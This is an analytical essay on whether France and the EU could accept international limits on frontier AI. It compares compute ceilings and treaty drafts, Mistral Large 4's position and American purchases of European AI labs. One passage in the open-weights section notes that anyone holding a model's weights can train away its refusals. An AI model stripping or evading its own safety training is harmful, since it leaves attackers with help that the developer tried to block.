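# France and the European Union as candidates for frontier AI restraint

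## What an agreement on frontier AI would ask of Europe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models. Since 2023, some researchers and campaign groups have drafted international agreements on restraint, under which a state would commit not to build AI above an agreed level, or not to allow it on its territory. The drafters fear misuse, such as cyber attacks or the making of biological weapons, and many of them also fear that people could lose control of the systems.

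France and the European Union (EU) are awkward candidates for a commitment to restrain frontier AI. They do not lead the field, so they would mostly be giving up the chance to lead it later, yet an agreement would hardly work without them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think a joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years, until the next closest actor caught up. They do not name that actor, but it could plausibly be a European laboratory.

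No treaty of this kind is in force, so the evidence on what Europe would accept comes from related matters, such as its treatment of its own AI companies, its dependence on American models and its record with nuclear weapons.

### Four kinds of restraint

People use the word "restraint" for at least four different things, and a government that readily accepts one of them may refuse another.

A compute ceiling limits the number of arithmetic operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a single model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and gives the usual reasons for limiting compute. More training compute tends to bring more capability, and compute depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can detect and count it. Compute is still a rough proxy for danger,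 and the proposed ceilings differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) to 10²⁵ FLOP in the proposal by the campaign group PauseAI. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

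A fixed ceiling on training compute also becomes less restrictive over time, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Their draft agreement therefore restricts some AI research as well as large training runs, so in Europe it could cover both university departments and companies.

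A time-limited pause may use the same ceiling as a permanent one, and differs only in having a date or condition that ends it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, design a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs beyond a critical threshold, either by controlling access to chips or by configuring the hardware itself. The length of the pause matters to a state that is behind. In its 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for six months, which would do little harm to a lagging state and leave the race much as it was. Scher and colleagues envisage a halt that could last decades, which would fix the ranking of states as it stood when the halt began, but would also keep the gap from widening.

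In a tiered regime, a few named states keep a capability that the others give up, usually in exchange for benefits. The effect on Europe would depend on which states are named. France could be in the upper tier and Germany in the lower, as with nuclear weapons, or both could be in the lower tier. Some drafters avoid the choice by reserving the upper tier for a shared institution. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Tolga Bilge under which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and no one could train models at or above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But they want no exemption for an international laboratory.

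Finally, procedural duties require a developer to test its model for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but let it carry on once it has met them. The EU's AI Act already puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which it treats as carrying "systemic risk". Such rules are not restraint on the strict definition, and European support for them is weak evidence that Europe would accept a ceiling. They do show that the EU is willing to write a compute figure into law, which would remove one technical dispute from a negotiation.

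### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Those who draft AI treaties borrow heavily from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which divides its 191 parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. They keep their weapons and undertake not to transfer them or help other states make them. All other parties agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to civil nuclear technology and commits those able to share it to do so, while Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The disarmament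 obligation falls mainly on the five nuclear-weapon states and sets no deadline. France joined the treaty only in 1992, as a nuclear-weapon state.

The nuclear bargain transfers imperfectly to AI. A state can renounce nuclear weapons and still run nuclear power stations, although uranium enrichment plants can serve both purposes. With frontier AI, the hazard and the commercial product are the same model. A state that abstains from building such models can benefit only from one built elsewhere, and unless it receives a copy, someone else also runs it. A tiered AI regime would therefore probably give abstaining states junior status, leaving them reliant on another state's frontier models on terms that state can change. The promise of disarmament also has no obvious counterpart in AI unless the leading states agree to stop as well.

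### Three proposals and Europe's place in them

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which does not specify a compute threshold. A network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would choose the threshold, revise it and audit models above it at intervals during development. A model above the threshold would face only these audits unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk, in which case the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty's duties are thus mainly procedural, which brings it closer to existing EU law than the other two proposals. It would still reach further than the AI Act in one respect, since its drafters would ideally include military models, which the Act excludes.

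Scholefield and colleagues write that the treaty would work only if the United States and China joined, but they do not say the same of any European state. The EU and France would each have a seat in the network because each has an institute, though the value of those seats is less clear. Scholefield and colleagues cite Marta Ziosi and others, who expect that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, so the institutes would have to recognise one another's results. Because most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, the French and EU institutes would accept foreign findings far more often than they would issue their own.

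Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, ask for much more. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and, for models that already exist, further training above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared facility open to inspection.

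These limits are well below the present frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and they count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. The ceiling is a tenth of the AI Act's compute threshold, so it would be illegal to train any model that meets the Act's compute test, as well as many smaller ones that fall outside the Act's strictest category. The proposal allows exceptions, such as for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

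The ceiling would formally apply to everyone equally, including American and Chinese companies, unlike the tiered rules of the NPT. Control of the agreement would be unequal, however, because the United States and China would be the only initial members of its governing Executive Council. They could amend the text by mutual agreement, while other parties could only recommend changes. A French laboratory that wanted to train a model at 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Both powers would also have to consent to sales of chip-making equipment, a trade in which the Dutch company ASML is central. A state could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

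The halt would also leave existing models in use. American companies would keep the systems they had trained before it began, and the draft's testing rules give a party access to a model it did not train only if the owner agrees. Europe would therefore have equal standing on future models but remain at a disadvantage on those already built.

France may have some room to bargain. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including France, and other states with large economic and military resources to join only if the agreement suits their interests. They leave the final membership of the Executive Council to negotiation. Germany could press a claim on economic grounds. The EU itself would find the argument harder to make because it has no seat on the Security Council and no army.

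The third proposal is an agreement among middle powers, states that can neither win an AI race nor stop it on their own, and it would begin without either superpower. It comes from a group of researchers whose earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, used the name "Vassal's Wager" for siding with a superpower and hoping for the best. The agreement would take effect once the signatories represented at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. For the technical limits, it relies on a separate verification framework, with Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft as the example, so the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would presumably carry over.

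Europe would be close to indispensable to this coalition, though far from sufficient. The EU produces somewhat under a fifth of world output at market exchange rates, which is nearly enough to meet the first condition. Its 450 million people are only about 5 or 6% of humanity, so meeting the second would require India or several other populous countries. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. Outsiders who crossed agreed red lines would face penalties up to full economic isolation. If the United States stayed out, European firms would face restrictions on American AI services before any American company had given up anything. Washington could also press members one at a time, and it is hard to see what would keep a government that relies on American troops in the agreement. This proposal gives Europe the most authority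 of the three, but it also asks Europe to make sacrifices first.

### Europe between the powers

Europe receives conflicting advice about its position between the United States and China. The research organisation Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence and urges democratic middle powers, including those in Europe, to exploit the United States' need for their help against China. Chatham House, the London think tank, suggests that such states could make themselves indispensable by specialising in one segment of the AI supply chain. Neither course involves restraint by anyone else. French and EU leaders say they want strategic autonomy, meaning the ability to act without another power's permission or supplies. A treaty that left the United States alone at the frontier would work against that aim, but one that stopped everyone might serve it, provided that Europe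 helped to run it.

Europe consists of several actors. France has nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the Security Council and an AI industry, and its president can commit the country in foreign affairs more freely than most European leaders can. The EU institutions make and apply EU law. The European Commission proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, adopt it. The other 26 member states have interests that may differ from those of France or the EU institutions. Germany has the largest economy, the Netherlands has ASML, and several governments in the east put American protection first. An AI treaty would probably be a mixed agreement, which both the EU and its member states must join because each holds some of the powers it involves.

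Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a start-up and a nuclear arsenal: what Europe stood to lose, what it asked for in return (e.g., money, access to technology, security guarantees or a vote), who decided, and whether Europe accepted a lower rank than the United States. A concession is more informative where a company, a laboratory or a weapon already existed, because it is easy to renounce something one does not have. Who decided matters because the owners of a French company who sell it to an American one may accept junior status for the company without any government having agreed to it for the country. As for rank, the NPT made unequal status part of the law, while MIRI's draft would apply the same prohibition to everyone and give two states control over it. A government that objects to the NPT's arrangement might still accept the one in MIRI's draft.

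## Mistral AI and what Europe would give up

Mistral AI probably has more to lose from a limit on frontier AI than any other European company. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in Paris in 2023, and its largest model, Mistral Large 4, came out as a preview on 6 October 2026. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, called it the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. It is still well behind the leaders in both countries. The size of the gap matters because an obvious argument for European restraint is that Europe would give up very little.

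### How far Mistral is behind

The preview of Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests into one score. Tom's Hardware counted at least five Chinese models with higher scores, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46. All five are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them. One of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 42 with about a third as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as Large 4. At list price, Large 4 cost $1.13 per index task, compared with $0.13 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

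The gap to the best American models is wider. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, which relies mostly on private test sets, so developers are less able to train their models on the questions. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, scored 58 on it, while the best open-weight models scored 32, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October, after three more weeks of training, and Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, ranked this version fifth among open-weight models. If his ranking refers to version 5, Large 4 scored 32 at most. That would put it at least 26 points behind Opus 5.5, and behind Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, which scored 36. In November another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, led the index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s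 Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

A general index misses some of what Mistral sells. The tests are mainly in English and mainly text, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Mistral says that Large 4 handles more than 160 languages, and it promotes the model's ability to locate objects in images. The preview also scored 82% on one of Artificial Analysis's three cybersecurity tests, the highest of any model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on it and Opus 5.5 scored 1%, but both declined some of the tasks, so these figures probably measure willingness more than ability. On another of the three tests, Astra scored 37% and Large 4 scored 16%.

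The difference in hardware is harder to measure because companies seldom publish what they use. Gerke's *Large 4* reports, from the company's own account, that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. For its predecessor, Large 3, released in December 2025, Mistral used 3,000 of the older H200 chips. Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, says that the company's Chinese competitors use two to three times as many chips and its American competitors far more, according to Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4, il modello AI con cui l'Europa sfida USA*. If he is right, Mistral achieves a lot with a small cluster, and its low ranking seems to reflect a shortage of equipment more than a shortage of skill.

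Mistral plans to have one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, a gigawatt would power about 500,000 chips of the current type, roughly 130 times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. Much of that capacity would presumably serve customers, and the American companies are expanding too.

Money is the main obstacle to that plan. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics. It was the largest equity round ever by a European technology company, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, had led the previous round a year earlier, investing €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11%, and Mistral's valuation has nearly doubled since then.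 Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March, about 16 and 35 times Mistral's September figure. Anthropic's February round alone raised $30 billion, more than eight times Mistral's. A gigawatt of AI computing costs tens of billions of dollars, so Mistral will need several more rounds, or large loans, to build what it has announced.

Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg both took part in the September round, which gives at least two governments a direct financial interest in Mistral's freedom to train models. American funds and Nvidia also took part, which raises a separate question about who controls the company.

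### What a compute ceiling would do to Mistral

Anyone who knows the size of a cluster can estimate how much training compute it delivers:

FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

The peak rate is what a chip could do if it never waited for data, and utilisation is the share of that rate which a real training run achieves. A Grace Blackwell chip has a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. With Mistral's 3,800 chips, a utilisation of 40% and a run of 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the result is:

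3,800 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The figure of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is an estimate of what the cluster can do in 90 days, and Large 4 may have taken less. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, the fragments of text from which a model learns. Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, but only 52 billion are active at any one step, according to Mistral (2026). To use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Mistral would have had to train it on about 95 trillion tokens, several times the roughly 15 trillion that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. With 30 trillion tokens, training would have taken just under 10²⁵ FLOP, before counting the later reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. The cluster estimate could also be too low, since 8-bit arithmetic would double the peak rate.

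This uncertainty matters for only some of the proposed ceilings because they are so far apart. The last row of the table is a hypothetical ceiling, ten times higher than PauseAI's, included for comparison.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Origin | Time for Mistral's cluster to reach it | Effect on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 4 minutes | Ends training of even small language models |
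| 10²³ | Bilge's plan, limit outside the joint laboratory | 7 hours | Ends training of large models |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 3 days | Rules out a new model on the scale of Large 3 or Large 4 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI | 30 days | Close to Large 4, and would probably stop its successor |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge's plan, limit for everyone | 76 days | Would stop a longer run or one on a larger cluster |
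| 10²⁶ | Hypothetical | 10 months | No practical effect until Mistral expands |

Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP or lower, Mistral would have to stop developing large models. A ceiling of 10²¹ would prevent it from replacing even its smallest products, because a three-billion-parameter model, small enough for a laptop, takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train on a trillion tokens. A ceiling of 10²⁵ or slightly more would allow a model like its present one but prevent most of the improvement that investors have just paid for. Only a ceiling of around 10²⁶ would leave Mistral unconstrained for now. But with 500,000 chips, the company could use that much compute in little more than two days, so even this ceiling might constrain it by 2030.

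None of these limits on training would remove a finished model. But the lower cap that Scher and colleagues set on further training of existing models, 10²³ FLOP, would affect Mistral almost at once. Lautier reports that three weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which a model completes tasks by typing computer commands. Even a tenth of Mistral's cluster would reach that cap in about three days. To remove Large 4 itself, an agreement would have to prohibit people from running or possessing models above the ceiling. Mistral could comply by switching off its own service, but it could not recall the copies that others have downloaded.

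The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP, also falls within the uncertain range. Mistral classifies Large 3 simply as a "General Purpose AI Model". That is consistent with the same formula, which gives about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 3,000 H200s running for 90 days. The company's documents do not classify Large 4, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* pointed out. If Mistral's public documents do not show whether its flagship model exceeds an existing legal threshold, a treaty with a similar ceiling would need access to training records as well as a count of chips.

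### Why open weights matter even behind the frontier

A state that joins a regime to limit the spread of dangerous AI has to control who can use certain models, and open-weight release gives up that control permanently. Before Mistral published the weights of Large 4, it monitored use of the preview, blocked malicious requests automatically and gave selected security companies and state authorities a private version to test, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Monitoring and blocking work only while users reach the model through Mistral's servers. Within days of the release, outsiders had published compressed versions of the model.

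Mistral reports that the released model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models, but concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. Refusals are trained behaviour, and anyone who holds the weights can train them away, as researchers have repeatedly done with other open models. The licence also does little to prevent misuse. Users may modify the model and use it commercially, and they need a separate agreement only if they sell access to it as a service, a restriction that protects Mistral's revenue.

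A model 26 points behind the leader could still be dangerous, because a model does not have to be the best to help someone break into a hospital's network. The developers of stronger models also limit what the public can do with them. OpenAI has restricted GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers, and Astra declines many security tasks. An attacker without approval may therefore get more practical help from a weaker model that runs on his own machines. Defenders can benefit in the same way, which is part of Mistral's reason for publishing its models.

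Open weights also weaken a compute ceiling. Anyone who downloads Large 4 gets the result of perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP of training and can build on it with a small fraction of that compute. Mistral recommends running a compressed version of Large 4 on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, which together have roughly the 16-bit capacity of nine or ten H100s. That is below the limit of 16 H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a user could run Europe's most capable model on equipment that the treaty's inspectors never see.

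For now, though, Mistral adds little to the supply of open models. The preview of Large 4 had a combined score of 50 on Artificial Analysis's three cyber tests, level with GLM-5.3-Flash and behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56, and anyone can download either of those Chinese models. A European ban on open release would accomplish very little while Chinese companies continued to publish. If China joined an agreement and its companies stopped, Large 4 and its successors would be among the most capable models that anyone could download, and the other parties would have good reason to press Europe to stop too. Europe's agreement to stop releasing open weights would therefore be worth most in a negotiation that already included China, and France would be unwise to offer it earlier without getting something in return.

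Stopping public release but allowing private copies would also be a smaller sacrifice than stopping training, because Mistral's large customers would keep much more of what they pay for. Mistral could still give a bank or a ministry a copy of the weights to run on its own machines, under a contract that forbids sharing them. The customer would keep control of its data and could not lose the model because of a decision in Washington. However, every such copy could still leak, and small firms and universities that now download models freely would probably lose out.

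### What Mistral says it is for

When Mistral announced its September funding round, it said that the first wave of generative AI had been about who could build the most powerful model, and that organisations now ask how to use AI without giving up control. It promises customers control over their data, models, computing capacity and finished systems, so that they don't depend on any single supplier's prices, plans or availability. Mistral says that it supports more than 125 global enterprises, including Airbus, HSBC and ASML, and that everything it sells builds on its frontier research.

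Lample, the company's chief scientist, made a narrower argument when Large 4 came out. He told Journal du Net that customers had complained of limited or no access to closed models when they wanted to defend themselves against cyber attacks. With Large 4, he said, they own the model and can use it without limit. Stock added that cutting off access to a model is much harder once copies of its weights are all over the internet.

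These are reasonable arguments for having a good model under European control, but weaker arguments for training ever larger ones. A customer that wants to keep its data in-house can use Large 4, or a Chinese model running on a European server. Companies need to keep training because they will lose customers, even those who value independence, if their models stop improving while others get better. An agreement that stopped their competitors too would ease that pressure. Mistral is also a poor judge of the matter, since its valuation depends on continued growth.

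In practice, Mistral has already accepted that it ranks below the American companies in general capability. Gerke notes that it compared Large 4 with other open-weight models and avoided comparing it directly with its American competitors' models. Mensch, the chief executive, claimed only that the model was better than the Chinese ones in certain respects, including cyber. The company is selling independence to customers who know better models exist. This still differs from junior status, because a customer that runs Large 4 does not rely on terms that another state can change.

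### Whether being behind makes restraint cheap

Europe might lose four different things, and each proposal would affect them differently.

| Possible loss | What would cause it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Present products | A ban on running existing models; otherwise only gradual ageing | At once under a ban, over some years without one |
| The option of catching up | Any ceiling below what the leaders have already used | At once, though the benefit was always uncertain |
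| Open-weight release | A rule against publishing weights, with or without a ceiling | From the next model |
| Insurance against a cut-off | A halt in Europe while others continue | Gradually, as existing models fall behind |

The case that Europe would give up little is strongest for present products. An agreement that left finished models in use would let Mistral go on serving its customers, and most European firms that use AI could turn to American or Chinese models if Mistral disappeared. A universal halt would also cost the American companies far more revenue than it would cost Mistral. But a government cares about what it would lose compared with carrying on, and a small company may matter more to the French government than its revenue suggests if it is the only one of its kind in Europe. The armed forces ministry, for example, has had an agreement with Mistral since January 2026 and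 could hardly replace it with a Chinese supplier.

The option of catching up is easy to overrate, because its value depends on a fair chance of using it and Mistral is at least 26 points behind. Its planned gigawatt would be an enormous increase, but its competitors will also keep expanding until 2030. The best evidence that Mistral could catch up is that Chinese companies have come closer to the leaders than it has, with less money and hardware than the American companies. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on version 5, 12 points behind the leader, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights by early November. That suggests a well-run laboratory can follow at some distance for a fraction of the cost, but it is weak evidence on whether such a laboratory could lead.

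A ceiling could preserve this option and might even increase its value. If states agreed on 10²⁶ FLOP, any company already training above that level would have to stop, while Mistral could expand until it reached the limit. Europe would catch up in the size of its training runs, though not necessarily in data or technique, without matching American spending. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴, Mistral would be barred from larger training runs along with everyone else, and the leaders would keep the better models they had already built. French negotiators who cared only about Mistral would therefore want the highest ceiling that still restrained the Americans. People who want a treaty to prevent superintelligence would object that such a ceiling is much too high, and Washington would have little reason to accept it.

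Insurance against losing access to other models is a better reason for Mistral to keep training than the hope of catching up, because it requires only an adequate model, not one near the lead. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded that the top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5, which had scored 60 on version 4.1 of its index, was unavailable. Users could switch to another Anthropic model that scored 56, and many would hardly have noticed the difference. If every American model had become unavailable, the best open-weight models left would have been Chinese ones that scored 44. A European government would then have had to choose between a large drop in quality and dependence on China for future versions.

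Mistral provides only partial insurance because it trains on Nvidia chips. An American government that cut off chip exports could prevent it from expanding, although the chips it already has would continue to work. Europe also has much of the protection already, since weights that a ministry downloaded in October 2026 will run for as long as it has suitable hardware, whatever Mistral is later allowed to train. By stopping, Europe would lose newer models to replace that one as it ages, and the staff who know how to build them. The loss of staff may be harder to reverse, since researchers who cannot train large models in Paris are likely to leave for somewhere they can.

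How quickly Large 4 loses value as insurance against losing American models depends on what the other parties do. If everyone stopped, it would remain about as far behind the American models as it is now, and would still be available if access to them ended. If a tiered regime let American companies continue, Large 4 would soon be too weak to replace the American models that European firms and ministries had come to rely on. Europe could reasonably accept a universal stop with the models it already has, but to accept a tiered regime it would need guaranteed access to American models in a form that Washington could not easily withdraw.

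## American purchase and funding of European AI laboratories

Mistral has few European peers left, partly because foreign companies have bought others. Since 2014 American companies have bought a British laboratory and a Finnish one. In September 2026 the chip designer Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Nvidia and Microsoft have also invested in Mistral. A country whose laboratories have foreign owners has less to give up in an agreement on frontier AI, but its government may also have less say over what those laboratories do.

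### From DeepMind to Hugging Face

Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind, a London laboratory, but did not disclose the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites reports of between $400 million and $500 million, while City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gives £400 million, about $660 million at the time. The staff stayed in London but reported to Google executives. Britain was then in the EU, so its departure in 2020 took DeepMind's researchers out as well.

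DeepMind could have stayed independent, according to 9to5Google, but Google offered computing power and cash. In return for selling, its founders got a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. An ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a human across most tasks, that DeepMind might create. DeepMind's managers later asked for more independence, perhaps through a partial spin-out or a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. Google ended those talks in April 2021. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review the laboratory's work. DeepMind had most of its bargaining power before the sale, and a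 state considering junior status would probably have most of its own before accepting.

Microsoft invested only €15 million in Mistral in February 2024. That July, the American chip designer AMD agreed to pay about $665 million in cash for Silo AI, a Helsinki company that AMD (2024) called Europe's largest private AI laboratory. AMD completed the purchase on 12 August. Silo AI mostly built systems for corporate customers such as Allianz and Philips, so it was hardly a frontier laboratory. But it had also trained open models for European languages on LUMI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Finland with more than 12,000 AMD chips. European public money had therefore helped to develop some of the expertise that AMD bought.

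Hugging Face is by far the most expensive of these companies, at $12.93 billion, and the least European. Three French entrepreneurs started it in 2016 and moved its headquarters to the United States a year later to raise money on a large scale, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Nvidia et Hugging Face*. Google, Amazon and Nvidia own shares in it, but no French fund does. About half of its employees work in Paris (Ossowski 2026, *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*).

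Estrada (2026) calculated that Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which suggests that it wants the company's position more than its income. Alliancy's *L'open source peut-il rester souverain sous la coupe de Nvidia ?* reported that Hugging Face turned down $500 million from Nvidia in late 2025 because it feared that such a powerful investor would influence its decisions. Clubic's *NVIDIA peut-il confisquer l'IA ?* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Nvidia himself in summer 2026. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to every model builder and not to require its chips. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027.

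### Aleph Alpha and the younger laboratories

Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company founded in 2019, was once Germany's main hope for a rival to OpenAI. It announced more than $500 million of funding in late 2023, though part of that was research and business commitments, and its revenue that year was less than €1 million. In September 2024 it stopped competing to build ever larger language models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, argued that a purely European language model was no longer a viable business, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.

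Aleph Alpha is merging into Cohere, a Canadian developer. Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* reports that the two companies announced the plan in April 2026 and signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. Regulators have yet to approve the merger. Cohere's shareholders will receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*.

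Unlike the other sales, this one had a government's open support. Germany's digital ministry described the deal as having high geostrategic value and plans to be an anchor customer. The merged company will have a second headquarters in Berlin, and the Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, will invest €500 million and host its systems. Cohere (2026) also promises governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty. Germany accepted that foreigners would own most of its best-known AI company, provided that German customers kept control of their data and a German firm ran the servers. Cohere is not American, however, and the German government might have been less willing to accept a buyer subject to US government decisions.

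Two younger laboratories are still independent but rely partly on foreign money. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes image-generating models. It raised $300 million in December 2025 in a round led by the American investors Salesforce Ventures and AMP. Yann LeCun, a French researcher who had led AI research at Meta, started AMI Labs in Paris to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026 from investors led by European and American funds, including Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Nvidia invested in both companies. Neither sells a general-purpose language model like Mistral's, but a compute ceiling would cover their training runs too.

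### What each kind of deal controls

The owner of a whole laboratory can decide what it trains, where it trains it and whether it publishes the result. The host government can still regulate what happens on its territory, so Finland could prohibit a large training run in Helsinki. But AMD could then move the run to an American data centre, and the staff in Helsinki could keep working on it remotely. A restraint agreement that covered only training on a state's own territory would therefore do little to restrain a foreign-owned laboratory unless the owner's government also joined.

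A minority investor usually has much less power than a full owner, but no fixed percentage determines when an investor has influence. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether Microsoft had influence over Mistral. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft bought convertible bonds, debt that converts into shares at a later funding round, which would give it less than 1% of Mistral. It had no board seat, no veto and no power to block special resolutions, the major decisions that need more than a simple majority of shareholders.

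Mistral had also agreed to use Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and to offer its main commercial models there. The CMA accepted that a cloud contract can amount to control even without shares, if the laboratory becomes so dependent that the supplier can influence its commercial policy. A contract might create this dependence if it were exclusive or required the supplier's consent to certain decisions. But Azure provided only a modest share of Mistral's computing capacity, and Mistral could sell through Amazon and others. The CMA concluded in May 2024 that it had no jurisdiction to review the partnership.

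The CMA gave a reasonable answer to the narrow question of whether Microsoft could steer Mistral's business. It had no reason to ask what would happen if the American government told Microsoft to stop serving Mistral. That question matters more for a treaty, and it applies even more strongly to chips. Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for data-centre AI chips, according to estimates in *Nvidia's Investment Boom*, a critical study by the Dutch research group SOMO. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software, do not run directly on other companies' chips, so switching is slow and costly. Nvidia invested in Mistral three times between 2021 and 2025, and Mistral reportedly borrowed $830 million to buy more than 13,000 Nvidia chips. Mistral would depend on Nvidia almost as much even if Nvidia sold its shares.

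### Why European laboratories sell

Founders can usually raise more money, faster, in the United States. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU venture capital funds raise 5% of the global total, compared with 52% for US funds. It also found that close to 30% of the European-founded start-ups that reached a $1 billion valuation between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. These figures cover all industries, but the gap in late-stage AI funding looks at least as wide. According to SOMO, Nvidia alone reportedly planned to invest $30 billion in OpenAI in 2026, as much as Anthropic's whole February round and far more than Mistral has ever raised.

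An AI laboratory spends much of the money it raises on chips, which gives Google, Microsoft and Nvidia an advantage over ordinary investors. They can offer a laboratory computing power as well as cash, and part of what they invest in a customer comes back to them as sales.

Staff have moved in both directions. Mensch came to Mistral from DeepMind, and his two co-founders came from Meta (The Straits Times, *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round*, 2026). Mistral's founders therefore gained some of their experience at American-owned laboratories, and a European government that drove such laboratories out might lose the founders of future companies like Mistral. A large company can also take a laboratory's staff without buying the laboratory. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, an American chip company, and hired its founder and other key employees.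 Nvidia valued the deal at about $17 billion in its accounts but stated that it had not acquired Groq. If an American company did the same to Mistral, it could take most of what makes Mistral valuable, and the French government might have no purchase to block.

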